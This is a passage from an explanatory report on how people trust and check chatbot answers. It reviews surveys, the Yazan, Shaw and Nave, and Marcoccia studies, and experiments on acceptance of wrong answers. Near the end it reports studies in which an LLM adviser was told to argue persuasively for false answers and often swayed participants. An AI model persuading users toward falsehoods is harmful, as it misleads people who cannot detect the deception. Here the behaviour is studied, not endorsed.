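Expectations may depend on how people think chatbots work. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults on the subject. Mishra (2026) reanalyzed the answers in *How do people think AI works?*. Of the respondents, 45% thought a chatbot answers a question by looking up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes the replies. Only 28% chose the answer Mishra counts as correct, that the chatbot uses patterns it has learned to guess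 which words should come next.

Regular users did no better. Among them, 44% chose the database answer and 27% chose the word-guessing answer. Using a chatbot may teach people little about how it works.

Mishra thinks that thinking of a chatbot as a database may lead people to trust its answers more than they should. It could at least lead them to expect the wrong kind of mistake. A database may have an outdated entry or no entry, and if there were no entry, they would expect the chatbot to return nothing rather than make up a book, its author and its publisher. So they might allow for old information and still be fooled by an invented citation like those Galactica gave Michael Black.

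However, the survey did not test whether people who believe that chatbots look up answers in a database trust them more. That belief is also less wrong than it was, because many chatbots now search the web and summarize what they find. Users who have seen a chatbot list its sources have some reason to think it looks things up.

Mishra also looked at a question about what it means for AI to "hallucinate". Of the respondents, 51% knew that it means making things up, 21% thought it means the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it means too many questions have overwhelmed the AI. Non-users did slightly better than users, 52% to 49%, but a gap that small could easily be chance.

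This question measures vocabulary as well as expectation. Karim, the parent who checked the label on the fever syrup, had seen chatbots make mistakes and could have expected another without knowing the word "hallucination". Some of the 51% presumably guessed. Still, the result means that many of the people who most need a warning about "hallucinations" will not understand it.

### Programmers

Programmers use AI more than almost anyone, and they often find out quickly when its code is wrong because it fails when they run it. Their opinions of AI are also the best documented of any profession's, because Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them every year.

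More than 30,000 people took part in the latest survey, and 14,304 of them answered a question about how much they trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives these results:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important decisions | 16% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
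| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 1% |

Stack Overflow reports that 87% of respondents trust AI's output to some degree, "a huge increase from 31% last year", but the answer options changed between the two surveys. In 2025, respondents said whether they trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI tools. The 87% combines every answer that contains some trust, including the most popular one, trusting AI only when its output is easy to verify, which is close to not trusting it. A programmer who distrusted AI and therefore tested everything would have counted as distrusting it in 2025, and could now choose that answer without having changed at all.

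The 2025 baseline for developers' trust in AI is uncertain. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives two figures for that year, 29% and 33%, while Stack Overflow now uses 31%. ADTmag also reports that 46% of developers actively distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025.

The 2026 answers show what respondents' trust depends on. Only 7% would rely on AI for important decisions. Programmers also seem to use AI mainly where they can judge its work. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they already know, while only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. In Lee and See's terms, this trust has high specificity because it applies to particular tasks, unlike the trust of people who think computers cannot lie.

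Programmers who used AI more often trusted it more, but those with the longest careers were the most suspicious of it. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted AI in the 2025 survey, compared with 30% of weekly users. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 20% of veteran developers highly distrusted AI's output and only 3% highly trusted it. Veterans may be better than beginners at recognizing code that runs now but will cause trouble later. They may also be quicker to dislike a new tool.

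These results may not hold even for all programmers. Our World in Data points out that anyone can take the survey and that Stack Overflow promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list. People who visit a site where humans answer programming questions may have a lower opinion of the AI tools that compete with it. No comparable yearly record exists for lawyers, accountants or teachers. In the Melbourne survey, 53% of employees of all kinds were willing to trust AI for their work.

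### Age and income

Young people use AI much more than old people and trust it somewhat more. In the Melbourne survey, 84% of people aged 18 to 34 used AI at least every few months, compared with 44% of those 55 and older. In the younger group, 51% trusted it, compared with 38% in the older group. Gottfried and colleagues report that about three-quarters of people 65 and older in the United States never use a chatbot, so those who do are unusual for their age and may not share their peers' doubts.

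American adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to predict that AI would have a negative effect on society and on themselves, yet they use chatbots. Their pessimism doesn't necessarily mean they expect wrong answers, since someone can fear for her job because she thinks chatbots answer well.

Income makes a bigger difference than age. In the Melbourne survey, 69% of people who placed themselves in the highest income group were willing to trust AI, against 32% of those in the lowest. Pew found a smaller gap for search summaries, with 63% of upper-income and 50% of lower-income Americans having at least some trust. Republicans and Democrats trusted the summaries equally. Perhaps richer people can afford better tools, or have jobs in which AI helps them more. They can also recover more easily from a mistake, and the Melbourne question about willingness to trust may partly measure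 that.

### Does knowing about AI make people more careful?

Studies of *AI literacy*, or how well people understand AI, seem to disagree about who is in danger. One might hope that people who understand AI expect it to make mistakes.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who scored lower on factual questions about AI were typically more willing to use it for various tasks. They traced this to the sense of magic people feel when, for example, a machine writes a poem and they have no idea how. The pattern did not hold for tasks that seem to need no human qualities, such as analyzing test results.

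In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from an American law school admission test, then estimated how many they had got right. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population working without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately.

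Tully and colleagues asked who wants to use AI, whereas Fernandes and colleagues asked who can tell how well they did with it. Roughly speaking, the first study gives reason to worry about people who know little about AI, and the second about people who know a lot. Both findings can hold, because the same person could easily be reluctant to use a chatbot for a poem and overconfident about a logic problem.

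To measure AI literacy, Tully and colleagues tested what people knew, while Fernandes and colleagues asked people to rate their own understanding. People who overrate their understanding of AI may also overrate their logic, in which case the result from Fernandes and colleagues would reflect self-regard as much as knowledge. The Melbourne survey also relied on self-ratings, which could explain why it found that people with higher AI literacy trusted AI more, when the findings from Tully and colleagues might suggest the reverse.

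In the study by Tully and colleagues, the low scorers wanted AI, but not because they thought it more capable. If that is right, teaching them that chatbots make mistakes may not put them off.

In the Melbourne survey, self-rated literacy was the strongest predictor of whether employees said they examined AI's output critically. Literate employees may really be more careful, or people who rate their knowledge highly may also rate their care highly. But among employees with similar self-rated literacy, those who trusted AI more reported examining its output less.

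## Do people who doubt the answers check them?

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can check it, ignore it or use it anyway, and doubt doesn't protect those who use it anyway. There are many surveys on whether people check answers but fewer records of what they do, and each kind of record misses some of the checking.

### What people say they do

In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% of participants said they always verify LLM answers, and 51% said they do so selectively. Some, like the participant who wrote "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me," will miss mistakes that look plausible. Another participant had a better rule and was more likely to check when a wrong answer would do more damage, when their own knowledge didn't help, and when the answer seemed illogical.

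Respondents to another survey, in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), slightly agreed that they often double-check answers, averaging 3.41 on a scale where 3 was neutral. They were close to neutral, at 3.10, on whether they assume answers are accurate unless proven otherwise. High-stakes subjects prompted 38.9% of them to check.

Computer science students report much more checking. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), 93% to 100% of students who used LLMs, depending on the assignment, said they had verified the output in at least one way. But the most consistently used method, at 71% to 82%, was manual reasoning, which can mean anything from reworking a proof to reading the answer and deciding that it makes sense. Students who are still learning the subject may not know enough to spot errors this way.

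The cybersecurity company F-Secure surveyed 1,500 American and British consumers in April 2026. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 89.5% of chatbot users accept some responsibility for checking answers, but that 70.1% check only sometimes, rarely or never. F-Secure treats this as a gap between belief and behavior, but about half of the 70.1% said "sometimes", which is what people would say if they felt responsible for checking and did it only when the question mattered. Like the Melbourne survey's 66%, the total combines very different habits. F-Secure also describes the 89.5% inconsistently, once as accepting "full or partial" responsibility and once as thinking it is "fully or mostly" theirs. A security company has some interest in making chatbot users look careless, so these figures deserve less weight than the academic ones.

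### An experiment that logged the checking

For *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne recorded which web pages people opened while deciding whether to believe a chatbot. They recruited participants online and kept 199 after removing those who had not paid attention. Each person answered six multiple-choice factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror.

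A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 showed participants its answer to each question, with links, before they had typed anything. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, and the questions with wrong answers were chosen at random. The researchers got both the right and wrong answers by asking the model repeatedly, so the study tested the model's own errors, not deliberate attempts to sell something or push a view. Half the participants got a neutral chatbot, and half got a warm one that used emojis and called each question amazing.

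Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button that opened a Google search, or consult any other website or chatbot. A browser extension, which they had agreed to install, logged the pages they visited. The researchers separated AI sources, such as other chatbots and AI search summaries, from all other pages.

Most people either checked on every question or never checked. Eighty-two people opened at least one non-AI page on each of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 opened one on some questions but not others. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people opened a non-AI page, so in Lee and See's terms, their checking had almost no resolution.

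Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of checking that Yazan and colleagues measured. For each additional 1.15 points of trust on a seven-point scale, the odds that a person opened a non-AI page were about 15 times lower. They interpret this as people's existing trust determining whether they check, but they measured trust after the task. Some of the association may therefore come from people who looked up the six answers, found several of them wrong, and then reported less trust.

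After each question, participants also rated how difficult it was for the chatbot, which is close to a measure of expectation. When they rated a question about two points harder on a seven-point scale, the odds that they had opened a non-AI page were about 1.5 times higher. So people did check more on questions where they doubted the chatbot, though they gave this rating, too, after checking.

Afterward, participants explained in their own words how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Of these, 33 said they always check, 115 said they check under certain conditions, and 51 did not mention checking. Many more people checked all six questions than said they always check. At least 61 of the 115 who said they check under certain conditions either opened non-AI pages on every question or never did. Their conditions may have held for all six questions, which were tricky, or people may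 be poor judges of their own habits.

People in the experiment probably checked answers more than they would in ordinary life. They had a search button in front of them, knew that an extension was logging the pages they visited, and earned a small bonus for each question. Even a glance at the search results counted as opening a non-AI page. Most people who began the survey left when they learned about the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

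Even though participants had access to the web, their odds of choosing the right option were about eight times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong.

### Why looking it up did not help

The next table shows which habits and attitudes went with higher or lower accuracy in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. "No clear effect" means the difference could easily be chance.

| | When the chatbot was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
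|---|---|---|---|
| **More trust in chatbots** | Higher | Lower | No clear effect |
| **Rating the question as hard for the chatbot** | Lower | Higher | Slightly lower |
| **Familiarity with AI terms** | No clear effect | Higher | No clear effect |
| **Opening more AI sources** | Higher | No clear effect | Higher |
| **Opening more non-AI pages** | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

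Trust made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answers, both right and wrong. The benefit and the harm canceled out because the researchers made the chatbot wrong half the time. If it had gotten five of the six questions right, the trusting participants would presumably have done better than the doubtful ones.

Doubting the chatbot on particular questions did not improve participants' results either. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but they also rejected so many right ones (underreliance) that they did slightly worse overall.

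More surprisingly, opening ordinary web pages was not associated with any improvement, even when the chatbot was wrong. One would expect someone who looks up a wrong answer to find the mistake.

The choice of questions explains some of this, because a participant who checked a wrong answer could find a respectable page that agreed with it. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that LLMs were known to get wrong, but current models could answer most of them. They therefore wrote five of the six questions themselves, looking for subjects on which websites disagree. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the most common misleading answer in the search results. For example, bottlenose dolphins recognized themselves in a mirror in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and several websites say that the elephants were first. Another question asked which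 South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia page ranked Venezuela higher, and Venezuela was the chatbot's wrong answer.

A check is only useful if the second source does not share the first one's mistake. Reading the label on a bottle of fever syrup is a useful way to check its strength, because the manufacturer did not get that figure from a chatbot or a website. Searching the web for mirror tests often turns up the same mistake. If models keep improving on questions that the web answers clearly, a larger share of their remaining mistakes may be on questions where a quick search is also misleading.

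Participants may also have stopped searching too early. Many said they looked for agreement between sources, and the chatbot's answer was always the first one they saw. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people took a single page that agreed with the chatbot as confirmation. The extension recorded which pages people opened but not what they read, so this explanation is a guess.

The analysis may also have missed some of the benefit of searching. It estimated the effect of opening pages among people who gave similar ratings of the question's difficulty for the chatbot and of their own confidence, but they gave both ratings after searching. Someone who finds a page that contradicts the chatbot will probably then rate the question as hard for it. If she answers correctly, the analysis will attribute her answer to that rating, even though the search led to both.

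Yazan and colleagues suggest checking with another AI tool instead, because people who opened more AI sources were more accurate. But a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they opened more AI sources than usual, so people who consult several AI tools may already be better at this kind of task.

The chatbot's warmth did not change how much people checked its answers. But people agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's, and only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when they explained their decisions.

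### Checking in ordinary conversations

For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of checking in real conversations with its chatbot, Claude. A Claude model classified what users did in 9,830 conversations with several exchanges each, sampled from one week in January 2026. Users checked facts or claims that mattered in 8.7% of the conversations and questioned Claude's reasoning when it did not hold up in 15.8%.

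Fact-checking and questioning were both less common in the 1,209 conversations where Claude produced something such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Fact-checking appeared in 5.5% of these conversations, compared with 9.2% of the others, so they were about 40% less likely to contain a visible check. Questioning was 3.1 percentage points lower, at about 13%. Users in these conversations put more effort into telling Claude what they wanted, for example by specifying a format or giving examples.

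Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished because it looks finished. It adds that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen, and that users may test the result somewhere else. A programmer who runs Claude's code has checked it far better than one who asks Claude whether it is sure, but only the question appears in the chat. The chat also doesn't show when a user looks up a date in another tab, shows a draft to a colleague or notices that a claim conflicts with what she already knows.

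The 8.7% shows that users seldom check facts by asking Claude about them. That may be for the best, because a second answer from the same model can repeat the mistake. The figure is not the share of users who check, or the share of answers that someone checks. Many conversations contain nothing to check, because the user wanted a poem or a friendlier email. The sample also excluded people who asked one question and left after reading the reply, and the data wouldn't show their checking either.

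Chatbots also don't always give people much to check. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies from two collections of conversations. Among the answers that qualified for this part of their analysis, 31.9% used language that attributed claims to a source, but only 1.33% contained a web address. A reader told only that "research shows" something doesn't know where to find the research. Answers that expressed uncertainty were slightly more likely to lead users to check than to object.

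### Who clicks the links?

People rarely follow the links in chatbot answers. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), participants used several chatbots that cite references. They paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. They were still mostly very satisfied with the answers, including those from a system whose references were less accurate.

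Search engines show the same thing on a larger scale. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examined 68,879 Google searches in the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary, and people clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of their visits to those pages.

They also clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with a summary, compared with 15% of visits without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one.

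Google said the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. Google has an interest in disputing the study, since publishers complain that the summaries cost them readers, but the method does have weaknesses. Pew ran the searches again in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some people may have seen a different page in March. Searches phrased as questions were also more likely to produce a summary, and someone who only wants to know when a shop closes has little reason to click anything. The difference between 8% and 15% may therefore be partly due to the kinds of searches involved. The 1% is a simple count, so this does not affect it.

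In Pew's August 2025 survey, 46% of people who had seen these summaries had little or no trust in the information. If such people made 46% of the visits to pages with summaries, and were the only ones who ever clicked a source, that 1% overall would mean they clicked one on only about 2% of their visits. This is a rough estimate, because the survey and the browsing records cover different people and different months, but no reasonable correction would raise it enough to suggest that they habitually check.

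People who distrust the summaries may still protect themselves by scrolling past them, choosing an ordinary result or going straight to a site they know. The browsing records don't show whether a person ignored the summary or believed it and left.

### Ignoring the answer, or using it anyway

For *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people in May 2024, of whom 63 had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these 63, 12 said they had cross-checked what it told them, and 30 said they had followed its advice. Even if all 12 were among the 30, the other 18 followed a chatbot's health advice without cross-checking it.

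People treated search engines differently. Of the 291 who had used one for health information, about half cross-checked what they found and 63% followed the advice. Yet the typical trustworthiness rating was 4 out of 5 for both chatbots and search engines. People followed chatbots' advice less often, which Yun and Bickmore interpret as greater caution. That would make sense if many doubters ignored the answer, which protects them from taking a wrong dose but also means they miss correct advice. People may also have followed chatbots' advice less often because they use chatbots more for questions that call for no action.

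A sample of 63 people is too small to support much of this. Even if the sample were random, which it was not, the true share who cross-check could be from about 11% to 30%. The participants were also online survey workers, probably more comfortable with technology than most people, and they described the chatbots of early 2024.

People who doubt an answer but neither check it nor ignore it are easier to find by watching people work. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 16 academics using LLMs for research tasks they had already planned, such as finding literature or summarizing a paper. The participants thought aloud for half an hour and did not know beforehand that the study was about verification.

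Nine of them said they did not trust LLMs, but they used them because they found them useful. Six noticed inaccuracies and let them pass. One saw that a summary named the model GPT-4 when the paper had used GPT-4V, and decided that the error "kind of doesn't matter". But the same person wanted to find out where the paper's data came from, because the purpose of the task was to understand the dataset.

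Six participants put off checking answers until they needed the information for something like a thesis or a review. This saves effort, since researchers never use much of what they read. But an unchecked claim can influence which papers they read next, and by the time they write, they may have forgotten which of their beliefs came from a chatbot.

A successful check could also lead people to stop checking. One participant, who had received inaccurate quotations before, looked up a new one and found its two halves in separate sentences of the paper. The participant accepted this and didn't check the next two quotations. Stopping there assumes that the model's accuracy is constant, but it can quote one passage correctly and invent the next.

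These 16 people are a small and unusual group, but they are the kind of users LeCun was counting on when he defended Galactica. They knew that models invent references, and some had seen it happen. They often checked whether a source existed and was respectable. They did not check everything, mostly for sensible reasons.

### When it makes sense not to check

Checking an answer is sometimes more trouble than the mistake it would catch. Suppose a man asks a chatbot which camera setting to use for a sunset. He could spend ten minutes reading the manual, or he could try the setting, which is probably right, and lose one photograph if it isn't.

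*The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated companies, applies similar reasoning to paid work. If a tool copies names and dates out of documents, checking its output takes much less effort than doing the job by hand, so the tool is worth having even when someone checks everything. In work that depends on judgment, checking can take nearly as much effort as making the decision. Checking everything then removes most of the benefit of the tool, which gives a busy employee a strong reason to stop checking.

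People can also choose how thoroughly to check. The mathematical model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that the first few errors are easy to detect and that finding the rest takes more effort, such as redoing a calculation or consulting an expert. Someone who reasons this way will often stop after a quick read, which catches a missing paragraph but probably not a plausible false citation.

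When F-Secure asked why people do not verify answers, 37.5% said they had no reliable source to check against, almost twice as many as the 19.2% who said it takes too long. If the other sources are as doubtful as the chatbot, even a check that takes no time may help little. The experiment with dolphins and elephants shows how that can happen.

How much checking is worthwhile also depends on how many mistakes a person expects. In the *Counting the Bandages* (2026) model of checking time, workers who believe there is less error spend less time looking for it. This is reasonable if the belief is true. But a lawyer who thinks a chatbot invents one citation in a thousand, when it really invents one in twenty, may reason soundly from that belief and still skip a check she would have made had she known the true rate.

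The calculation can also go wrong because the mistake harms someone else. An employee who leaves a figure unchecked saves ten minutes, while the customer who relies on it may lose a lot of money. Skipping the check is then reasonable for the employee but a bad choice for the two of them together.

Whether an answer is worth checking depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, how much effort the check takes and how reliable the check is. In many cases the choice is clear. Reading the label on a bottle of fever syrup takes a few seconds, and the wrong dose could seriously harm a child, so Ruth ought to read it even if she believes the chatbot is right 99 times out of 100.

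## How often do people accept wrong answers, and does their trust follow accuracy?

Most people leave some answers unchecked, so the harm from wrong answers depends largely on how often people accept them. Researchers can't measure this from records of ordinary conversations, because nobody has marked which replies were wrong. Instead, they secretly make a chatbot give wrong answers to some questions and count how many people accept them.

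### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the right answer is five cents, because if the ball cost ten, the bat alone would cost $1.10.

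In the first of their three studies, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory. 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could choose to open ChatGPT on the same screen. For each puzzle, a hidden instruction made ChatGPT give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation. On any other subject, it behaved normally.

In Shaw and Nave's study, people working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with ChatGPT got 71.0% right when it was right, which is 25 points higher, and 31.5% when it was wrong, which is 14 points lower (Shaw and Nave round this to 15).

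These averages include the puzzles on which people never opened the chat, almost half of the total. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes the same changes as what happened when participants consulted the AI, which understates the effect of consulting it. If an unopened chat makes no difference, the whole 14-point loss came from the 53% of puzzles on which people opened it, and every 100 wrong answers they saw would have caused about 27 extra mistakes.

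### What the 73% and the 80% measure

In the first study, people who opened the chat gave its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. The other commonly cited figure, 73.2%, is how often people who opened the chat gave its wrong answer across all three studies, including participants who worked against a clock or for money. In this pooled data, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

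Both figures leave out the wrong answers that people never saw. When these are included, people in the first study adopted ChatGPT's wrong answer on only about 42% of the puzzles where it would have given one. News reports often don't mention that the higher figures cover only answers people saw. Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reports only that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. Shaw explained the limit in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*.

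These figures also don't measure how many mistakes ChatGPT caused. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, presumably often with the same answer ChatGPT gave others, since Shaw and Nave had chosen errors that people tend to make unaided. Someone who already thinks the ball costs ten cents, and sees ChatGPT agree, counts as accepting a wrong answer but would have given it anyway. So 100 wrong answers from ChatGPT can lead to about 80 acceptances but only 27 extra mistakes.

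Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They counted every accepted wrong answer as surrender, but they could not observe how closely people had scrutinized the answer. Their count would therefore include someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

People who used ChatGPT were more confident in their answers (77%) than people working alone (65%), even though ChatGPT was wrong about half the time. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from ChatGPT were not reliably less confident.

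People using ChatGPT also did better overall, getting about 51% of the puzzles right compared with 46% for people working alone. If a right answer from ChatGPT adds 25 points and a wrong one takes away 14, it would have to be wrong on about 64% of the puzzles before people were better off without it. That threshold is so high only because the puzzles were hard. A nurse who already knows the correct dose would gain nothing from asking ChatGPT and could be misled by a wrong answer.

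### Who resisted, and what helped

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first study, someone whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer after opening the chat. Someone who scored one standard deviation higher on a short reasoning test had about a quarter of the odds. People who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chat less often and did better when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave, like Yazan and colleagues, measured trust after the task. But Shaw and Nave's participants hadn't been told how they had done, so discovering ChatGPT's errors is less likely to have lowered the trust they reported.

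In the second study, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The limit cut accuracy without ChatGPT from 46.9% to 32.6%. But once people had opened the chat, they followed wrong answers about as often with the limit (72% of the time) as without it (75%).

Payment and feedback helped more. In the third study, with 450 people, about half earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers, while the others rejected 20%. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones, 92% compared with 88%, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

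However, payment and feedback also made people better at solving puzzles on their own. The table shows the share of puzzles that people in the third study got right.

| | Without ChatGPT | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No payment or feedback** | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| **Payment and feedback** | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, the unpaid group scored about 12 points lower than without it, and the paid group about 19 points lower. The difference between these losses could be chance, because each person solved only one puzzle without ChatGPT. The paid group made fewer mistakes than the unpaid group when ChatGPT was wrong, but there is no sign that motivated people lose less from a chatbot's wrong answers.

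Because the same people received both payment and feedback, this study can't show which of them helped.

### Small stakes

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) varied only the payment. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text rarely mentions such details, so the LLM they used got nearly all the questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

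In one of five experiments, with 812 people, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing by declining.

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI, no money at stake** | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| **No AI, money at stake** | 21% | 33% | 38 |
| **AI available, no money at stake** | 1% | 10% | 76 |
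| **AI available, money at stake** | 2% | 17% | 74 |

Money made people slightly more careful. They asked the AI for advice on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 when no money was at stake, and got more answers right. But they almost never admitted that they didn't know. In two later experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people of the money before every question. People with AI advice then declined to answer 7 to 8% of the time, compared with 39 to 41% for people without it. One of these experiments showed the advice automatically, as search engines do with AI summaries, and the results were similar.

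Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on advice that is usually wrong can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants did not know the advice was usually wrong. Someone who has asked chatbots about dozens of films and rarely caught a mistake has good reason to take the advice and feel confident. The mistake is expecting the same accuracy on a kind of question where the advice is less reliable. In Lee and See's terms, such trust has low specificity.

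Ten cents is also a small stake. These experiments make it less likely that people accept wrong answers only because the answers don't matter to them, but they can't show how a parent would act on an answer about a child's medicine.

### Can people learn from a chatbot's mistakes?

Willison thought that people lose their illusions about ChatGPT by using it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a few bad experiences are enough to do that.

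Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an LLM adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again. The researchers warned them that the adviser might not always be correct. They had told the LLM to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

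Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. In both, the fifth question was one they had been very unsure about. The third experiment, with 420 people, assigned feedback at random and made the test much harder for the adviser. The fifth question was now one that the participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer.

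The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| | Adviser right until then | Right half the time | Wrong until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsure, with feedback** | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| **Unsure, no feedback** | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| **Sure and correct, with feedback** | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| **Sure and correct, no feedback** | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people relied less on an adviser that had been wrong. Without it, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. (The percentages for unsure people are high partly because someone with little confidence may switch answers anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have done so by chance in the first experiment.)

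Feedback protected people from a bad adviser but made them more vulnerable to a good adviser's first mistake. In the third experiment, the adviser was always wrong on the last question, so the bottom two rows show the percentage of people who gave up a correct answer. An adviser with a perfect record until then persuaded 67% of those who had feedback and 38% of those who had none. Ordinary chatbots are more like the good adviser, because most of their answers are right.

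### Noticing a mistake without losing trust

People who got no feedback did notice some of the falsehoods. On the early questions of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them in conversation, they adopted 81% of its right answers but only 48% of its wrong ones. In the second experiment, they rated the adviser that was always wrong as mistaken more often than the one that was always right, but they were just as willing to follow it on the last question.

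Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. That would be sensible, because a disagreement shows only that at least one of them is wrong, and people can learn from an adviser's mistakes only if they recognize them. Participants were often wrong themselves, including on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

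This is why using a chatbot may not be enough to correct a user's expectations. Programmers get clear feedback when their code fails, and users could easily confirm the mistakes in Willison's examples, such as failed arithmetic. Someone who asks about the causes of a medieval war gets no such feedback. If the answer contradicts something he half remembers, he may decide he misremembered.

Lower trust did not always change behavior. In the first experiment, people who had watched the adviser be wrong four times rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, but most of them still adopted its next answer. They were unsure of their own answers, and the adviser had given them an argument.

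The adviser in these experiments was a model trying to mislead, so its answers were closer to malicious output than to honest mistakes. Participants could not tell the difference even after feedback showed that the adviser was always wrong, and rated accidental error and deliberate deception as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). A model that is honestly mistaken might argue less skillfully for its answer, or admit the error when a user objects. Even when instructed to persuade, the LLMs gave up their position in 8% of the conversations where it was false.

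The experiments covered only five short conversations, and people may learn more over months of use. Only psychology undergraduates took part in the condition without feedback. In a fourth experiment, adults recruited online also learned from feedback, so that result is not limited to students.

### Are chatbots more persuasive than people?

The fourth experiment compared an LLM with human advisers. Across all five questions, people gave the LLM's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%, including cases where they had agreed with the adviser from the start.

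The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge of the subject. The researchers told them which answer to defend, so about half the time they argued against their own answer. When they had to defend a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the LLM. The 65% therefore describes non-experts defending an assigned position, and an expert such as a pharmacist might do much better.

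The label "AI" probably didn't produce the LLM's advantage. The instructions mentioned only "an advisor", and people with a human adviser were about as likely to be persuaded whether they thought the adviser was a person or a machine. The LLM's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages, and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for the humans.

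On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed with the participant, LLMs arguing for a false answer persuaded participants 63% of the time. Human advisers persuaded them 65% of the time when arguing for a true answer, but only 33% of the time when arguing for a false one. A poor argument can be a sign that an answer is wrong, and LLMs give fewer of these signs.

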